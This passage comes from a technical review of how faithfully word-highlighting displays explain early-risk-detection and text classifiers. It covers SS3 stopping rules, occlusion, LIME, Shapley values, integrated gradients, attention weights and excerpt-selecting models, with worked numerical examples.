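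A precision of 0.44 means that more than half the alarms were false. Another of their tests suggests that the stopping rule caused some of these false alarms. When SS3 read each user's entire history before deciding, its precision was 0.63 and its recall 0.60. When it read post by post and could stop at any time, its precision was 0.42 and its recall 0.77. Those figures imply about 50 alarms with the whole history and about 95 without it. Assuming the settings were the same, anyone whose final totals pointed to depression would also have triggered an alarm when SS3 read post by post. So SS3 flagged about 45 users whose complete histories would not have triggered an alarm, and roughly four-fifths of them were not depressed.

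### Identical colours, different outcomes

Suppose two users write the same two posts in opposite orders. One post favours "depressed" by 2 points and the other favours "not depressed" by 5.

| Order of posts | Lead for "depressed" after one post | After both posts | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, then −5 | +2 | −3 | Yes, after one post |
| −5, then +2 | −5 | −3 | No |

Highlighting would colour each word the same in both histories. Only the order explains why one user triggered an alarm, because the rule stops at the first crossing and cannot withdraw an alarm.

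The slope rule can raise an alarm even when a user's "depressed" total is far behind the other total. If the "depressed" total rises by 0.05 and the other by 0.01, the ratio is 5, which is enough to trigger the rule. Burdisso and colleagues found errors of this kind in their results, including a false alarm at around a user's 60th post caused by a very small change. They suggest requiring a minimum change, perhaps of 1 point, before the rule applies.

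The colours would mislead someone reviewing such an alarm, even though each one would accurately show a word's score. A score of 0.05 would leave the post almost blank, so the reviewer would look for a brighter post elsewhere in the history and mistake it for the cause. A truthful display would have to state that the ratio rule caused the alarm and print the two changes, which would make it obvious that the grounds were weak.

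### A threshold that depends on other users

In their 2019 competition paper, Burdisso and colleagues noted that SS3 ranked users by risk better than it decided when to raise alarms, and they suggested using information from all users. Loyola and colleagues adopted such a rule in 2021. Thompson and Errecalde (2025) describe a later version in *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder*, their paper on the entries from the Universidad Nacional de San Luis (UNSL) in MentalRiskES, a Spanish-language competition. The task was to use Telegram and Twitch posts to distinguish users at high risk of a gambling disorder from those at low risk.

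The system's SS3 entry keeps the usual two totals, P for high risk and N for low risk. After k posts it computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(P − N)/k))

Dividing by k turns the running totals into averages, so people don't get a higher score merely by posting more. A score of 0.5 means that the totals are equal. The system raises an alarm if

score > median + 0.5 × MAD

where the median is that of all users' current scores and MAD is their median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the median.

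Take a user who scores 0.525, which means that P exceeds N by an average of 0.10 per post:

| Median of all users | MAD | Threshold | User's score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.525 | Yes |
| 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.525 | No |

The user has written the same words in both cases, and SS3 would colour them the same way. Only what other people wrote differs. Margins this narrow are realistic. Thompson and Errecalde show a high-risk user whose scores stayed close to 0.5 and who triggered an alarm at the seventh post.

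The rule also raises alarms in any group, even a healthy one. By definition, half the users lie at least one MAD from the median. If the scores spread evenly to both sides, at least a quarter of the users are at least one MAD above the median and therefore exceed a threshold set half a MAD above it. With a bell-shaped spread, about 37% exceed it. Slides from the same laboratory, UNSL (2022), list a multiplier of 2 for an SS3 entry in a depression task, which would put about 9% of users above the threshold with the same spread. Choosing the multiplier therefore requires a guess about how common the problem is, and colouring one person's posts cannot show that guess. But the display could plot the user's score against the threshold at each step, since the system has to compute both anyway.

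Thirteen teams made 38 submissions. The SS3 entry came second with a macro F1 of 0.563, behind another UNSL entry with 0.567. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over the two classes. These scores are low. Of the 160 users, 83 were high-risk and 77 were low-risk. The SS3 entry classified 93 correctly, an accuracy of 0.581, while labelling everyone high-risk would have got 83 right. One rival's published figures exactly match those of a system that labels everyone high-risk, and that rival had the best (lowest) ERDE5 in the competition, 0.274 against 0.515 for SS3.

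Thompson and Errecalde attribute the poor results largely to the data. Every user gambled to some degree, and the two groups shared 735 of their 1,000 most frequent words. A display for this system could be completely faithful and still explain judgements only slightly better than a constant guess.

### Why the display colours "durante"

Thompson and Errecalde illustrate SS3's reasoning with a Spanish sentence about someone who played for hours on BingX, a cryptocurrency exchange, hoping to win back the previous day's losses. The display shows a curve beneath the words that climbs as the sentence goes on. It colours "BingX", "rebote" (rebound), "divergencia" (divergence) and "durante" (during) as evidence of high risk, while "jugué" (I played) counts slightly towards low risk. Most people looking for signs of a gambling problem would treat "played" as a sign of risk rather than "during",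 so if the display is faithful, the model has a weakness.

But there is a reason to doubt that it is faithful. Thompson and Errecalde state that they trained this SS3 model on character trigrams, which are sequences of three letters, and the display gives scores to whole words. They don't explain how they got from one to the other. There are at least three possibilities:

- The entry may really have used words or word sequences, with "character trigrams" a slip in the description. PySS3's *Visualization Tools* describes a display that works with word sequences, sentences and paragraphs, and does not mention letters. In this case the colours would be the model's own.
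- The software may have added up the trigram scores inside each word. "Durante" contains "dur", "ura", "ran", "ant" and "nte", and the last two also occur in "antes" (before) and "bastante" (quite a lot). The colour would then reflect fragments common to many words, and long words would tend to look stronger because they contain more fragments.
- The display may come from a separate SS3 model trained on words. The team did use SS3 to pick 25 gambling-related words for the vocabulary of another entry, and the list includes "BingX", "rebote" and "divergencia". In this case the colours would describe a model that raised no alarms in the competition.

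The overlap with that word list suggests that a word-based model produced the display, but it doesn't show whether that model was the one that competed. Anyone with the code could find out by deleting "durante" and checking whether the competing model's score falls by the amount shown.

This example also omits the stopping rule. The sentence was invented and classified alone, so there were no other users from whom to compute a median. The display shows why SS3 leaned towards "high risk", but a real alarm would also have required comparison with that median.

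### Models that reread

BERT and other transformers can process only a limited amount of text at once, so another of the 2025 gambling entries used a sliding window. A Spanish version of BERT takes the newest post and a fixed number of earlier ones as input and outputs a probability of high risk. When the next post arrives, the window moves forward and the model processes the overlapping posts again.

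Rereading allows a model to revise an earlier interpretation. *When Only Time Will Tell* (Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen, 2024) studied this in "restart-incremental" transformers, which process the whole text again whenever a word arrives. It used sentences that mislead the reader at first. In "This is the public service", for instance, "public" looks like the main noun until "service" follows. BERT's internal representation of the first noun moved by an average of 0.41 when a second noun followed and 0.34 when a comma did, on a scale where 0 means no change in direction. The representation therefore changed in both cases, but somewhat more when the meaning had to change. The sentences were short and resolved the ambiguity within a few words, so the experiment doesn't establish how often a risk classifier revises its classification of a whole post.

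Revising earlier scores still creates a problem for highlighting. Suppose a user writes "I can't take this any more" and then, in the next post, "Third defeat in a row, we need a new goalkeeper". A model that reprocesses both posts may lower the first one's score. If it had already raised an alarm, a display computed afterwards would show the lower score, which played no part in the decision. To explain the alarm accurately, the system would have to save the text in the window and its colours when it raised the alarm. SS3 avoids the problem as long as nobody retrains it, because a word's score never depends on later words.

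The stopping rule for this entry counts the rounds in which the probability reaches 0.6 and raises an alarm at the tenth. A round still counts even if the model later scores the same posts lower. Neighbouring windows overlap, so with a ten-post window one alarming post could in principle produce all ten rounds. A display could accurately show the running count and the posts in the window each time it went up. A reviewer could then see whether the ten high probabilities came from ten worrying posts or from one.

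Requiring several high probabilities in a row before raising an alarm doesn't guarantee that most alarms will be correct. In Thompson and Errecalde (2024), *A Time-Aware Approach to Early Detection of Anorexia*, two BERT systems raised an alarm only if the current probability and the previous ten all exceeded 0.7. They found 99% and 96% of the users with anorexia, but only 35% and 42% of their alarms were correct.

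### Stopping rules that a model learns

Thompson, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection*, trained a transformer to take delay into account when it classifies. They appended the number of posts read so far to the text in the window and penalised late detections during training. Including the number of posts raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.83 on a depression task and from 0.85 to 0.90 on an eating-disorder task.

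In another test, the depression model received one sentence, "I haven't slept well for a long time", with the post count set to 10, 20 and so on up to 100. The model classified the sentence as a sign of risk at some counts and not at others. In this model, the stopping rule is part of the classifier, and the post count is an input like any word. A display that colours only the sentence would leave out an input that can reverse the decision. A simple remedy, based on this test, would be to print the count beside the text and show what the decision would have been at other counts.

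Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, keeps the classifier and the stopping rule apart but trains both. A language model called MentalRoBERTa converts each post into a list of numbers, and the system keeps a running average of these lists, so it never has to reread old posts. A small network turns the average, along with the user's word and post counts, into a probability of depression. A second network decides whether to stop. It has five inputs:

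- the current probability of depression
- the change since the previous round
- the highest probability so far
- the number of the round
- the number of words the user has written

The system raises an alarm once the second network's output has been at least 0.5 for three rounds in a row, but never before the fifth round.

The stopping rule uses the word count because depressed users in the training data wrote about 2.6 times as much as the others. The amount someone writes can therefore help trigger an alarm, and so can the number of rounds that have passed, but coloured words show neither. The rule is easy to examine because it has only five inputs. The system could list their values for each of the three decisive rounds, and a developer could halve the word count and see whether the alarm disappears.

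Learning the rule brought little measurable benefit. Chiu set aside 179 users for validation, 20 of them depressed. A fixed threshold of 0.5, with the same three-round condition, found all 20 and raised 17 false alarms. The learned rule found 17 and raised 16 false alarms, yet it had the better ERDE50, 0.0267 against 0.0274. The scores are consistent with three of the fixed threshold's correct alarms coming after the 50-round deadline, when ERDE50 penalizes a correct alarm as much as a miss. The learned rule's advantage would then be one fewer false alarm. On the official test of 523 users, with the same language model, the learned rule had an ERDE50 of 0.07 and an F1 of 0.69, against 0.08 and 0.72 for the fixed threshold.

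Chiu's error analysis shows why a reviewer needs to see the evidence separately from the stopping rule. Nine control users in the validation set triggered alarms at the sixth or seventh round in every version of the system, with probabilities above 0.97. They had written with empathy about other people's depression or about their own past episodes. No reasonable stopping rule would have prevented these alarms, because the classifier had scored their words too high. The slope rule, by contrast, raised false alarms on unremarkable scores, so the fault was in the rule.

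### Progressive Inference

Decoder models such as GPT-2 and Llama process text from left to right, and their internal state at any word depends only on that word and the ones before it. A decoder trained as a classifier can therefore output a prediction after every word at almost no extra cost. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Inference*, use these intermediate predictions to produce attributions. Each word's attribution is the change in the score for a class when the model reads it:

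φ(i) = p(i) − p(i − 1)

Here p(i) is the score after word i. Adding up the attributions cancels every intermediate score and leaves the final score minus the starting score. The colours therefore account for the whole change in score, as they do in SS3.

Unlike SS3's scores, however, the attributions depend on word order. Suppose a film-review classifier starts at 0 and produces these scores for "positive":

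| Word | Score after reading it | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| film | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| was | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| not | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| bad | 0.6 | +1.4 |

The display would colour "bad" bright green and "not" red. The colours accurately record how the score moved, but a reader could easily conclude that the model treats "bad" as a positive word. Deleting "not" would not raise the score by 0.9 either, because the model would then read "bad" without "not" before it. A word's attribution describes only its effect after the words that came before it.

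To test the attributions, Kariyappa and colleagues masked whole texts, restored the words or sentences from highest attribution to lowest, and tracked the probability of the correct class. A higher average probability means the attributions ranked the supporting text higher. On film reviews, the method scored 0.951, compared with 0.916 for the best rival using similar computation and 0.855 for a random order. It beat all the rivals using similar computation on five of seven datasets. A version that needs more computation runs the model on many partly masked copies of the text and combines the results to approximate Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of other words. This version scored highest on all seven datasets.

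Kariyappa and colleagues use an intermediate prediction to approximate what the model would predict with the rest of the text masked, and they list the possible mismatch as a limitation. The mismatch doesn't matter for a stream of posts, because the later text doesn't exist yet and the intermediate prediction is the model's actual output at that point. If a system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, the simple differences show exactly how the score reached it, word by word or post by post. The version that needs more computation does better in tests but is less suitable here, because it uses altered copies of the text that the system never processed when it raised the alarm.

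A decoder also cannot change its internal representation of an earlier word, as Madureira and colleagues point out, so the colours already on screen stay valid as new posts arrive. In the film example, "not" keeps its red colour after "bad" reverses the verdict. Drawing the threshold across a curve of the scores would let a reviewer see which word or post took the user's score over it, and whether the score later fell back below it.

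## Scoring words after the fact for opaque classifiers

Unlike SS3 and linear classifiers, BERT and other transformers have no fixed word weights to display. To colour a text, developers instead use post hoc methods, which give each word a single score by altering the text or analysing the network's response to it. The main families are occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and gradients. They define a word's contribution differently, so they can colour the same text differently for the same model.

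### Why a transformer has no single weight per word

A transformer represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers, and its attention steps combine the words in a weighted average whose weights are positive and sum to 1. If a review consists of the word "perfect" repeated several times, a linear classifier's score rises with every repetition, but the transformer's average stays the same because the items are identical.

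Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) used this in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* to prove that a transformer cannot represent a sum of word weights, except in trivial cases such as a constant output. The proof leaves out the position information that real transformers add to each word, which could in principle let a model count repetitions, so they also tested unmodified models. They gave ten words fixed weights between −1.5 and 1.5, generated texts whose labels depended on the sum of those weights, and trained several networks on them. When they repeated the word "perfect", the transformers' output hardly changed, regardless of the number of layers. Simpler, fully connected networks learned the sum fairly well.

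Leemann and colleagues propose describing each word by two numbers. Its value v is the score it would get alone, and its importance s determines its share of the average:

score = Σ α(i) v(i), where α(i) = e^s(i) / Σ e^s(j)

Suppose "great" has a value of 2 and "the" has a value of 0.5, and "great" gets three times as much weight as "the":

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| "the" | 0.5 |
| "great" | 2.0 |
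| "the great" | (1 × 0.5 + 3 × 2.0) / 4 = 1.625 |

The word "the" has a positive score alone but lowers the total by 0.375 beside "great", so no single colour for it would be right in both texts.

Leemann and colleagues used two numbers per word to predict a transformer's output after random word deletions, with up to 70% less error than the closest competing method. Single scores were more competitive at ranking words. SHAP, which gives each word one number, tied with the best version of the two-number method in a test that deleted words from film reviews in order of their scores. A display with one shade per word may therefore highlight the right words but misrepresent how much each one matters.

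### Removing one word at a time

Occlusion scores a word by removing it and measuring the fall in the model's output:

φ(i) = f(text) − f(text without word i)

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, likewise define a token's influence as the effect of removing it. They note that each removal requires another run of the model. Scoring every word in a 200-word text this way takes 201 runs, including one on the full text.

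A toy classifier shows the main weakness of occlusion. It looks for three words, A, B and C, and A and B are redundant, because either one is enough:

| Words in the text | Probability |
|---|---|
| none of the three | 0.10 |
| C only | 0.15 |
| A or B or both, without C | 0.90 |
| A or B or both, with C | 0.95 |

The text to explain contains all three words, so its probability is 0.95. Deleting only A or only B doesn't change the probability, because the other word is still there. Deleting C lowers it to 0.90. Occlusion therefore scores A and B at 0 and C at 0.05, so the display highlights only C, the weakest cue.

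These numbers are correct, since no other single deletion would change the result. But a reader who assumes the model didn't use the blank words will be badly wrong, because deleting A and B together lowers the probability to 0.15. Such redundancy is common in real texts. For example, if a post mentions both "Prozac" and "antidepressant", the explanation might leave both words blank. Testing every pair of words would reveal this, but a 200-word text has 19,900 pairs, and the test would still fail if the text contained a third synonym.

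### LIME's local linear fit

LIME removes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for any classifier. For a text, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of its words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight π that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
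4. Fit a linear model g that predicts the classifier's output f from which words are present, by minimising Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies z.
5. Display the coefficients of g for a limited number of words.

LIME's best-known example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion, and so revealed a shortcut that could not be seen from the accuracy alone. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

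How LIME defines "close" affects the result. For text, as *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) points out, a copy's weight depends only on how many words are missing, and a width setting controls how fast the weight falls. The toy classifier gives these coefficients:

| Which copies count | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost only those with one word missing | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| LIME's default sampling and width | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
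| All eight possible versions equally | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

LIME reproduces occlusion when its neighbourhood is very narrow, but with the default settings it gives C nearly four times its true effect. A linear model cannot represent "A or B", and the regression partly compensates by raising the coefficient of C. A poor fit for some words can therefore distort the score of another, though the distortion is probably smaller in longer texts, where one deletion changes less of the text.

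Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear near the text. They suggest measuring how well g fits the sampled copies and showing the user the result. For the toy text with only C left, the default fit predicts 0.56, but the classifier outputs 0.15. Displaying this error would warn the reader, since the colours alone don't show it.

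### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their SHAP method on them. The calculation starts with none of the words, adds them one at a time, and credits each word with the change it causes. It then averages the credit over every possible order. The equivalent formula for a text of M words is

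φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present, and the sum covers every set S that does not contain word i.

Three words have six possible orders. A comes before B in three of them and raises the probability by 0.80 each time. In the other three, B has already raised it, so A adds nothing. A's score is the average, 0.40. B likewise gets 0.40, and C gets 0.05 because it adds 0.05 in every order. The three scores sum to 0.85, which is the difference between 0.95 for the full text and 0.10 for a text with none of the three words.

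Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores plus a starting value must add up to the model's output. A missing word must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score must not fall. They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it gives the most weight to copies that are almost complete or almost empty. A text of 30 words has more than a billion subsets, so exact calculation is seldom practical, and SHAP estimates the values from a sample.

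Uniqueness doesn't make the scores easy to interpret. Compare the toy classifier with two others that have the same effect for C:

| How A and B work | Shapley values for A, B, C | Full text | After deleting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one adds 0.80 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Only both together add 0.80 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Each one adds 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

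All three would produce the same display, but occlusion distinguishes them. Deleting A has no effect on the first (a score of 0), a large effect on the second (0.80) and a moderate effect on the third (0.40).

Occlusion and Shapley values are both correct for the original toy classifier, because they measure different things. Occlusion measures how much the score drops when one word is removed from an otherwise complete text. A Shapley value is a word's share of the total rise in score from a blank text to the complete one. Shapley values are better for a developer looking for shortcuts, since occlusion would miss A and B. Someone who wants to know whether the decision would have been the same without a particular word needs occlusion.

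### Gradients and integrated gradients

Developers with access to a network's internals can compute a gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the numbers in a word's embedding change slightly. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all the words. Each gradient contains as many numbers as the embedding, often hundreds, and the developer has to reduce them to one score. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares several ways to do this. The gradient's length is never negative, so a display that uses it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding keeps the sign.

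Gradients fail as importance scores where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

The toy classifier has the same problem. To compute its gradients, let a, b and c vary continuously from 0 (absent) to 1 (present):

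p = 0.10 + 0.80 (a + b − ab) + 0.05c

The gradient for A is 0.80 (1 − b), which is zero when B is fully present. Plain gradients therefore give 0, 0 and 0.05, as occlusion does.

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

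For text, the baseline can be an embedding of all zeros. In the toy classifier, the gradient for A falls steadily from 0.80 to 0 along the line, so its average is 0.40. The method gives scores of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.05, matching the Shapley values. In practice, it needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

The agreement with Shapley values depends on how the network behaves between the baseline and the text, where the embeddings correspond to no words. Replacing a + b − ab with a + b² − ab² leaves the output unchanged for every combination of whole words, but A now gets 0.53 and B gets 0.27. Two classifiers could therefore give the same output for every possible text and still produce different colours. Sundararajan and colleagues give another example in which integrated gradients assign all the credit to one input while Shapley values split it equally, and concede that preferring either result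 is somewhat subjective.

### Choices the reader does not see

A typical highlight display doesn't show the assumptions behind its word scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they want researchers to report them along with the highlights.

One assumption is what counts as removing a word. Software may delete the word, replace it with a placeholder or another word, or set its embedding to zero. Lopardo and colleagues show for a small transformer that LIME gives a word a score near zero if the placeholder affects the output about as much as the word did. If a placeholder in C's position also added 0.05 in the toy classifier, C would get no colour.

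Some versions of SHAP replace hidden words with values from other texts, while others use values that are likely given the remaining words. According to Sarpong and Commey, these approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, which words in a sentence never are. If a method hides "York" in "She moved to New York", a likely replacement is "York" itself, so the output will barely change, whereas a random replacement could change it a lot.

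Removing words also produces text unlike anything in the training data. LIME might turn "A dull plot, yet Spielberg makes it shine" into "plot yet it", and the classifier's response to that fragment may reveal little about how it handles real reviews. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent alternatives. It scored 34%, 87% and 135% higher than LIME at ranking words on three datasets. But keeping a sentence fluent can mean changing a whole phrase, which divides the credit among several words.

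Random sampling adds noise to the scores. A text of 100 different words has about 10³⁰ partly masked versions, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in their timing example. Two runs on the same text can therefore rank words differently, especially words with similar scores. A developer can repeat the calculation and show how much the scores vary, but a single set of colours doesn't show this uncertainty, whether it came from 100 copies or 100,000.

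Finally, all these displays force interactions into a sum. Suppose a sentiment model gives these probabilities of "positive":

| Words present | Probability |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.40 |
| "bad" | 0.10 |
| "not bad" | 0.80 |

Adding "bad" before "not" lowers the probability by 0.40, while adding it after "not" raises the probability by 0.40. The Shapley value of "bad" is the average of these effects, zero, so the display would leave the word blank although it has a large effect in either order. "Not" has a Shapley value of 0.30. Shapley interaction values, which *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) examines, measure the joint effect of a pair of words. A display would have to link words as well as colour them to show these values.

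A model's builder can also shape such displays to mislead readers while barely changing the model's predictions.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are "complete" and "linear". A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. When the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, a linear method scores each input as if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

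Suppose someone sees only the attribution and wants to know how the model responds to small changes in one input, such as whether slightly raising an applicant's income would help or hurt. The theorem shows that if the model could be any of a sufficiently varied class, such as neural networks of reasonable size, no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The proof constructs models that behave in opposite ways near the input but receive the same score, which is possible because the score also depends on how the model behaves far away, at the baseline.

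The theorem covers inputs that can take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly apply to word deletion, where a word is either present or absent. But the example of three classifiers with identical Shapley values shows the same weakness, since a score of 0.40 for A was compatible with a deletion effect of 0, 0.40 or 0.80. The theorem can apply to integrated gradients on embeddings, but it then concerns small changes to an embedding, and few readers of a highlighted text care about those.

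Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images. None of the experiments used text, so they don't establish how often the problem occurs in text classifiers.

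The theorem limits what a user can infer from certain kinds of score. Sarpong and Commey describe it more broadly, as showing that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. Attributions are still reliable for linear models, and gradients correctly describe the effect of sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also test the change they care about directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions about a model's smoothness, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which it was sensitive to ten suspect inputs. For a suspect word in a text, one deletion shows whether the prediction depends on that word alone.

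*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a different limit, for inputs that tend to occur together. If inputs A and B always appear together in the training data, one training run might produce a model that uses only A, and another might produce an equally accurate model that uses only B. A faithful ranking of the inputs would have to differ between the two models, so a ranking that stayed the same after retraining would be wrong for at least one of them. The paper also reports a test on text, which used attention to rank words in ten slightly altered copies of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.637, and "extremely" outranked "poor" in about half of them. The paper's theorem does not formally cover attention in transformers. A display can still be faithful to its own model despite this instability, but the instability is a reason not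 to treat one model's highlights as a discovery about language or people.

### The dispute over attention weights

Lopardo and colleagues recount the dispute over whether attention weights are a ready-made explanation of a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed two tests. If attention explains a prediction, the weights should correlate with other measures of importance, such as gradients and occlusion, and substituting very different weights should change the prediction. Attention failed both tests in their experiments on several language tasks, and they concluded that it does not provide meaningful explanations.

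Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) largely accepted the first test but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights without changing the rest of the trained model, creating combinations that training would never have produced. A fairer test would train a whole model to make similar predictions with different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not disproved attention's usefulness, and that attention could be one explanation among several. Later studies found that attention patterns trained to be misleading performed poorly, which suggests that ordinary attention learns something useful.

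Attention weights can highlight the wrong words even when they are useful to the model. Suppose a model gives "the" an attention weight of 0.7 and "dull" a weight of 0.3, and the next layer gives them contributions of 0 and −2 before weighting. The output is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6, which comes entirely from "dull", but an attention display would make "the" more than twice as bright. Lopardo and colleagues prove for a one-layer transformer that gradients and LIME take the later layer into account, while raw attention ignores it. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show evidence against a class.

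Recent results support this criticism. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compared how each method ranks words when explaining different possible classes. For raw attention and for rollout, which combines attention across layers, the rankings for different classes had a correlation close to 1. The highlights explaining why a review was positive would therefore be nearly the same as those explaining why it might be negative. In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, attention-only methods also did notably worse on text classification than SHAP or gradients.

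A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some are much more informative than others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random parts of the input from a set of training examples, measured the effects, and learned how much to rely on each head to predict those effects. On new examples, the resulting scores were about as accurate as those of methods that perform many removals, and they took far less computation. Without this calibration, an average of the raw weights was often inaccurate, and a display based on it should not count as an explanation of the prediction. These experiments concerned language models generating text, so the method needs a separate test on classifiers.

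### How much the methods disagree

How much the methods disagree depends on which ones are compared. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. Related methods can agree much more closely. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) found a correlation of 0.8 between LIME and SHAP scores on Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions, when both explained a large language model's predictions. This agreement is unsurprising because both methods mask random sets of words and fit a sum to the results.

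Methods from different families agree less. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a version of integrated gradients to rank sets of written explanations for 10,880 commonsense questions. The two methods ranked the same explanation first only about 20% of the time. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found correlations between 0.42 and 0.80 among SHAP and two gradient methods on a sentiment model. The inputs were 116 internal features of the network, so the correlations may not hold for words.

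To find out why methods disagree, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences with random labels. In one dataset, each text was 20 full stops and commas in random order. Since no position held any evidence, each method's top-scoring token should have been equally likely to appear in any position. On a scale where 0 means perfectly even, plain gradients scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, while integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. A model trained on noise may still come to rely on some positions more than others, but both methods were applied to the same models, so that reliance can't account for the difference between their scores.

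Kamp and colleagues also tested models that had learned almost perfectly to recognise text about causes and effects. Each test item had three sentences, and the items included every order of the same three, so the strongest cue should have appeared equally often in each position. For causal texts and ModernBERT, LIME's choices were almost perfectly even across positions, with a score of 0.01, while a version of SHAP scored 0.11. In most of their comparisons, the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased. An outlier is therefore suspect, but the majority can still be wrong, because methods with the same assumptions can share the same error.

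When methods disagree, that alone doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether any is. Occlusion and Shapley values disagreed completely about A and B in the toy classifier, and both were correct. Published tests also conflict on whether LIME or integrated gradients is better, so a developer could find support for either. In Leemann and colleagues' deletion test on BERT, where lower is better, LIME scored 0.024 and integrated gradients scored 0.557. In *LIME-LLM*, where higher is better and 0.5 is chance, integrated gradients scored 0.665 on a different set of film reviews and LIME scored about 0.51. The datasets and measures differ, and a deletion test favours methods that calculate their scores by deleting words.

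## Classifiers that select an excerpt and predict from it

Post hoc methods have to estimate which words a trained classifier used. A select-then-predict classifier avoids this estimate by limiting the text used for prediction. Its selector picks some of the words or sentences, and its predictor receives only those and chooses the class. The excerpt is a rationale and has no scores, so a display can colour it in a single shade.

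### Training the two parts

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained both components together, without ever showing the selector which words a person would pick. For a text with the correct rating y, training minimises

cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ z(t) + λ₂ Σ |z(t) − z(t−1)|

Here z(t) is 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it drops it, and ŷ is the rating the predictor gives after reading the kept words. The λ₁ term penalises long excerpts. The λ₂ term counts the switches between kept and dropped words, so it penalises fragmented ones. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ at twice λ₁, which gives these penalties for "A dull plot, yet Spielberg makes it shine":

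| Excerpt | Words kept | Switches | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shine" | 1 | 1 | 3λ₁ |
| "Spielberg", "shine" | 2 | 3 | 8λ₁ |
| "Spielberg makes it shine" | 4 | 1 | 6λ₁ |

If the last two excerpts led to the same prediction, training would favour the longer one. An excerpt can therefore include words like "makes" and "it" that only make the excerpt readable. Later versions often replace the length penalty with a target length. For example, *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) penalises excerpts whose share of the text differs from a preset level.

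Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews that rate appearance, smell and palate separately. For appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance. For words chosen by attention weights, the figure was 81%. The selector clearly found the right passages, but matching people's markings measures plausibility.

Training the selector is difficult because it either keeps or drops each word, so its choices can't be adjusted gradually. The method instead samples several excerpts per text and makes those with lower loss more likely. The results can be erratic. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on sentences from film reviews with five random seeds, and one version's F1 score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

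Their simpler pipeline, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

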